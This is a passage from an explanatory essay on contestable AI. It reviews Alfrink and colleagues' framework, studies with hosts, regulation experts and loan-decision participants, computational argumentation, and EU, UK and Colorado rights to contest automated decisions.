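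The metaphor draws on agonistic pluralism, the theory of democracy behind the framework's view of conflict. Chantal Mouffe, who developed the theory, argues that a society that insists on consensus may erase differences and hide who holds power. In her view, democracy should instead turn enemies into legitimate adversaries who remain free to challenge the values and powers behind any settlement. For AI, this means an organisation must be able to revise or reverse a system's design as well as its individual decisions.

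The researchers found signs of two rival metaphors in the ten concepts. In the Black Box metaphor, the problem with AI is that nobody can see inside it, and the remedy is more information. In the Sovereign metaphor, people fail to coordinate for the common good and need a benevolent, all-knowing machine to guide them.

The researchers linked nine mechanisms in the concepts to these metaphors. They assigned four to the Arena: human review, interactive controls, varied penalties and better handling of reports. They assigned explanations, scrutiny tools and notifications to the Black Box, because the designers had mostly used them to give people facts without justifying the rules or inviting a reply. As a result, two of the framework's own features were assigned to a rival metaphor. A scrutiny tool such as a dashboard showing error rates is useful to a critic only if someone has to answer the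 criticism.

The Sovereign received the remaining two mechanisms, incentives for socially beneficial renting and an annual assessment. The assessment would give every resident a provisional risk score, the data behind it, and the political parties' opinions of the policy. One designer argued that many hosts don't know they are breaking the rules. A yearly warning could save some of them from a large fine, but to provide it the city would have to score everyone, including people nobody had reported.

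Alfrink and colleagues take the four Arena mechanisms as a sign that the metaphor works. But the designers had just heard an introduction to the Arena, so four out of nine could also mean that it influenced them only modestly. The researchers inferred the rival metaphors themselves and call them their best assumptions. Some of the sorting is debatable. In one concept, a notification lets the accused person contest the report or offer to make amends to the neighbour, which is much closer to a dispute between adversaries than to a one-way message.

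The Arena designs also may not contain much of Mouffe's theory. A host who says that the model has the wrong address is disputing a fact and may accept every rule the city has made. Mouffe's adversaries dispute the rules too, which for holiday rentals would mean arguing about how many tourists a neighbourhood should take and who may profit from them. Participation in policy-making comes closest to this, but only two of the ten concepts included it, both partially.

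### What hosts wanted

The camera-car interviews and the workshops left out decision subjects. A later study of the rental model, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), helps to fill this gap. The researchers, who included Alfrink, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked each participant to imagine that the model had flagged their home, then asked what they would contest, how they would do it and what information they would need.

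The hosts wanted information that would help them understand the decision and do something about it, and they wanted to know who in the city government was responsible for what. They also wanted to discuss the information with officials and outsiders, such as legal advisers, and to get support from the city and from others in the same position. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contestation goes beyond individual appeals and requires many people to cooperate.

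This gives some support to the framework's provisions for representatives and group action, and suggests a personal dashboard would not be enough for many hosts. The participants were well placed to imagine the situation, and the researchers chose people with different levels of knowledge about AI. But the city had never deployed the model, so none of them had received its score, waited for an inspector or tried to get an official to change a decision.

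## How researchers and lawmakers have responded

TU Delft's research portal lists 61 Scopus citations and 321 downloads for the framework paper by Alfrink and colleagues. The citations show that researchers know the paper, but not that anyone has built anything with it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) lists the paper's practices among the non-technical ways to support contestation. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) borrows the paper's definition and some of its features, such as human review and ways for affected people to find each other.

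Yurrita (2023) extends the idea of lifelong contestability in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*. Yurrita reasons that if people can contest a system at every stage, explanations must also cover why an organisation developed and deployed it. For example, a courier with a parking fine would learn why the city chose camera cars over officers on foot. Leofante and colleagues think ordinary technical explanations may already help people contest decisions.

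*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) calls for shifting the focus from AI systems to organisational culture and criticism in particular situations. This is a fair challenge to the framework, since an office could install all five features while its staff still treated complaints as a nuisance.

### What regulation experts made of it

Lawmakers often treat explanation and contestation as if one led naturally to the other. In *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), including Alfrink, interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions to find out how the two are connected. Some of the experts had worked on the EU's AI Act or served on the expert group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines.

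Each online interview took about 90 minutes and had three parts. The experts first sorted 40 cards into categories of their own. Each card described a way to explain or contest a decision, such as "requesting new decisions". Next they discussed software that the French family benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The software covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts had to advise both the agency and a fictional woman whom the software had flagged. Finally, they explored a map of 648 academic papers, in which a line joined any two papers that shared at least four references.

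Many experts made a single pile for transparency or explanation, but they rarely made one for contestability, and instead spread the contestability cards over piles such as "appeals procedure", "judicial remedies" and "auditing". The researchers concluded from the interviews that people can contest a decision alone or collectively, and that they can go to court or use other channels, such as a mediator or an ombudsperson. The experts knew the legal channels well, but many had barely heard of the design research on contestability. One said they normally used the word "redress".

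The experts also doubted that contestation would help much where the policy behind a system is unfair. One said of the flagged woman that "she doesn't stand a chance", because the chosen indicators were biased against people like her and she could do little about them. An appeal might show that the agency had her income wrong, but it would not change which households the software flags. Several experts therefore thought that people should contest patterns of decisions together, for example through class actions.

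Another worry was that the agency would get more complaints than it could handle if it made contesting easy. One expert thought citizens had a duty of good faith not to contest an acceptable decision merely to delay it. Schmude and colleagues suggest involving citizens early, in discussions about values and policy more than technical details, partly to avoid "excessive contestation" later. This is in some tension with the framework's agonistic view, in which disputes are useful. An agency that counts fewer complaints as a success may be tempted to make complaining harder.

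The sample was small and European, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own networks. The study is good evidence of how people close to regulation think, but it can't show what would have helped the woman in the example.

Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026), in *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, later tested a more practical kind of help. They worked with social counsellors to design an interface for understanding and contesting the output of a welfare-fraud system. Counsellors, as a third party, can learn to use the interface once and then help many clients.

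### Whether contestability makes decisions feel fairer

One of the original arguments for contestability was that people accept a procedure more readily if they have a voice in it. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues tested this with 267 people and a loan application scenario. They varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision, and asked participants how fair the process seemed.

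Contestability made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) suggests that merely having a human present may not be enough. The experiment could have missed an effect, though, and its participants only imagined a loan decision, so they had less to lose than real applicants. The experiment also measured how fair the procedure seemed, so a bank with a biased model might score well if its appeal page were friendly.

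Researchers have since looked more closely at who provides human oversight. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues examined how different combinations of people and software affect the perceived fairness of a decision in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. This question is more useful to designers than asking only whether a human is involved, because an inspector with seconds to look at a photograph and an official with an hour for an interview both count as human oversight.

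Evidence is mixed on whether explanations lead people to challenge automated decisions. Schmude and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that explanations alone did not lead participants in the loan experiment to question the decision-making process as a whole. In another study, participants began to challenge the system when they saw which changes to a case would have changed the result, because this exposed inconsistencies. An organisation therefore can't assume that publishing explanations will make people contest bad decisions.

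### Can a machine take part in the argument?

Amsterdam's civil servants pointed out that contestation is expensive if every objection needs a conversation with an official. Leofante and colleagues want software to do some of this work. They argue that a contestable system must be able to explain itself step by step, assess the grounds of an objection and revise its decision-making when the objection succeeds. Some current explanation methods tell people what they could change to get a different result, but these methods are "one-shot" and don't allow follow-up questions.

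Their example is a bank whose software lends only to people in continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant could contest the result with evidence that her employer had encouraged the break for training. If the break was parental leave, she could contest the reasoning in her case by arguing that it shouldn't count against her. A regulator could contest the rule for all applicants. Strictly speaking, the applicant needs no explanation to contest the result. To contest the reasoning, she has to see how the software reached its conclusion about her, and the regulator needs an explanation of the whole model. If the objection succeeds, the bank can add exceptions for training and parental leave.

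The proposed method is computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a dispute as a network of arguments that attack or support one another. Under one common rule, an argument stands if nothing attacks it, or if arguments that stand defeat all its attackers. Suppose argument A is "she had a career break, so refuse the loan", and B is "the break was for training, so it should not count". B attacks A, and nothing attacks B, so B stands and A falls. If the bank adds C, "our policy counts every break", then C defeats B and A stands again.

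This lets the applicant see exactly which argument defeated hers, and the software will apply the same method to the next applicant. But the calculation only works out what follows from the attacks it contains. Somebody must first decide whether the bank's policy is a good enough reason to defeat B, which may be what the applicant disputes.

Sarra makes a similar objection. As Alfrink and colleagues summarize it, computational logic can explain how a decision came about, but a proper reply must also address why. The framework does not apply this principle consistently. Its section on human review rules out fully automated handling of such disputes, yet its section on safeguards allows "automated dispute resolution mechanisms" when two systems give conflicting results. The two passages are compatible if software settles only technical disagreements, such as two different readings of a number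 plate, but the paper doesn't set that limit.

Diakopoulos also holds that AI systems can't and shouldn't judge these disputes, because the disputes concern norms as well as facts. A loan applicant might say that the bank has her debts wrong, or that a norm of fair lending should override the bank's policy. However, his idealised process lets the AI system justify its decision and argue against the challenge. He emphasises power, since courts, politicians and the media can in different ways compel an answer or force a change. In practice, he notes, operators may deny responsibility, withhold information or delay.

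The two sides are therefore closer than they first appear. Today's language models can produce reasons as well as calculations, which weakens the claim that a machine can only explain "how". The objection about authority still holds, because a bank that uses its own software to assess a challenge to its own rule is judging its own case, however well the software argues. Software could reasonably help the applicant state her case, check the facts and correct obvious errors, as long as she can take any remaining dispute to someone independent. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that the complete systems they want still need considerable engineering, so there is little evidence yet about how applicants would fare.

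### Who may contest what

Some legal rights let a person contest an automated decision, while others only entitle them to an explanation. Some of these rights apply only if no human takes part in the decision.

| Law | What the affected person can get | Decisions with human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and the right to contest the decision | Generally excluded, though a court ruling has narrowed the gap |
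| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Included, for most types of high-risk system |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and the right to contest the decision | Excluded if the involvement is meaningful |
| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Reasons, correction of wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Included if AI was a substantial factor |

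The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Organisations may still make them if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if another law authorises them. The GDPR itself guarantees a right to contest the decision only in the first two cases. In the third, the authorising law must provide "suitable measures" to protect people. Public bodies usually act under such laws, so the best-known right to contest automated decisions is weakest in the public sector, the setting that the researchers who developed the framework know best.

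The word "solely" also makes it hard to tell which decisions Article 22 covers. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign the refusal. But the article probably doesn't apply if the employee considers the score along with other evidence.

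Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this problem because it covers decisions that an organisation makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article gives the person a right only to an explanation, so they need another law to challenge the decision. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for this right, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, on which the right depends.

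Colorado's 2024 AI law covered areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care, and provided for an appeal even where a human made the final decision. The state postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so there is little evidence from it about how such appeals work.

The British right has applied since 5 February 2026. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that its safeguards do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the result. A person may have a right to contest a decision if the official merely rubber-stamped the recommendation, but the evidence of rubber-stamping is inside the organisation. To make such cases easier to judge, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which offers organisations tools for working out when human intervention counts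 as meaningful. In the loan experiment, the chance to contest a decision made a procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. Laws that remove the right to contest because an organisation has added human oversight may therefore make procedures seem less fair.

Huq would fill part of the gap with an older duty from English public law. In the 1970s *Tameside* case, the courts held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. A minister had ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools because he doubted it could select grammar school pupils in time. Teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but the minister had not established whether the council could manage without them. Huq argues that, under this duty, an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should ask whether the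 system is suitable and reliable, as well as checking the facts of the case.

A court will find a breach only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Administrative law scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is demanding enough for AI. Huq replies that the standard can adapt, because the more an official relies on a system, the more important information about that system becomes. Even if Huq is right, the duty is a poor substitute for Article 22C. Claimants have to go to court to enforce it, and it binds only public authorities, so it would not help someone whose loan application was refused by a private lender.

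Older law sometimes helps people more than any of these provisions do. The Amsterdam courier can object to a parking fine even though an inspector has looked at the photographs, because ordinary Dutch tax and administrative law allows objections whether software or a person made the decision.

### Rights after a decision and duties before it

The individual rights in the table closely match two of the framework's eleven elements: explanations, and human review and intervention requests. Each right arises from a decision about a particular person, and none lets a group of couriers challenge the choice of training data or demand a different measure of error.

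Law as a whole covers much more of the framework. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires risk management, technical documentation, human oversight, quality management and monitoring after deployment. Some public bodies and companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a system. The GDPR requires impact assessments for risky processing of personal data. These duties correspond roughly to the framework's safeguards, quality assurance, risk mitigation and third-party oversight. But organisations answer mainly to regulators for them. A decision subject may complain to an authority that an organisation has neglected a duty, but complaining does not give them a say in how the organisation carries it out.

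Agonistic development has the least legal support. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of affected people or their representatives during an impact assessment "where appropriate", which gives organisations wide discretion not to consult them. The clause does not require a continuing debate or give participants any power over the result.

This makes the last section of the framework paper hard to accept as a description of the law. Alfrink and colleagues write there that people subject to automated decisions "have the right to human intervention throughout the AI system lifecycle". Earlier in the paper, they say that requests for human intervention are necessarily made after a decision, and that the GDPR ties the right to fully automated decisions. The earlier passages are right about the GDPR. The closing sentence makes better sense as a moral claim or a proposal for changing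 the law. If it is a proposal, Alfrink and colleagues would need to specify who could demand intervention before any decision had affected them.

A better-drafted right could still achieve little. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that organisations can win deference by displaying procedures that change hardly anything in practice. It assesses procedures by whether an affected person can see how to challenge a decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and remedy that make sense. It also calls for reviewers to have guaranteed access to the record and for successful challenges to lead to changes in policy, much as the monitoring loops in the Amsterdam research would.

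### Influence or parallel development

Official bodies have reached several of the same conclusions as the framework. The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in EU institutions, writes that human judgment can enter at the design stage, during operation or in later audits, and that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes. In the United States, Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* presents 17 recommendations from a workshop on government AI, including building contestability into a system from the moment an agency considers using automation.

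Laws and official guidance that resemble the framework are only weak evidence that it influenced them. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, both before the framework was published in 2022. The British provision largely repeats rights from the GDPR. Almada had also argued for contestability by design in 2019, so a later official could have found the idea there or worked it out from the GDPR. No official document is known to cite the framework, though nobody appears to have searched for one systematically. The Dutch authority says its guidance on human intervention draws on scientific literature, among other sources, so the framework could have influenced it.

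Interviews by Schmude and colleagues suggest that design research on contestability has had little, if any, influence on EU law. If it had shaped the AI Act, people who worked on the Act should have recognised it. One expert, on seeing how large the field was, wondered "in which world I was living".
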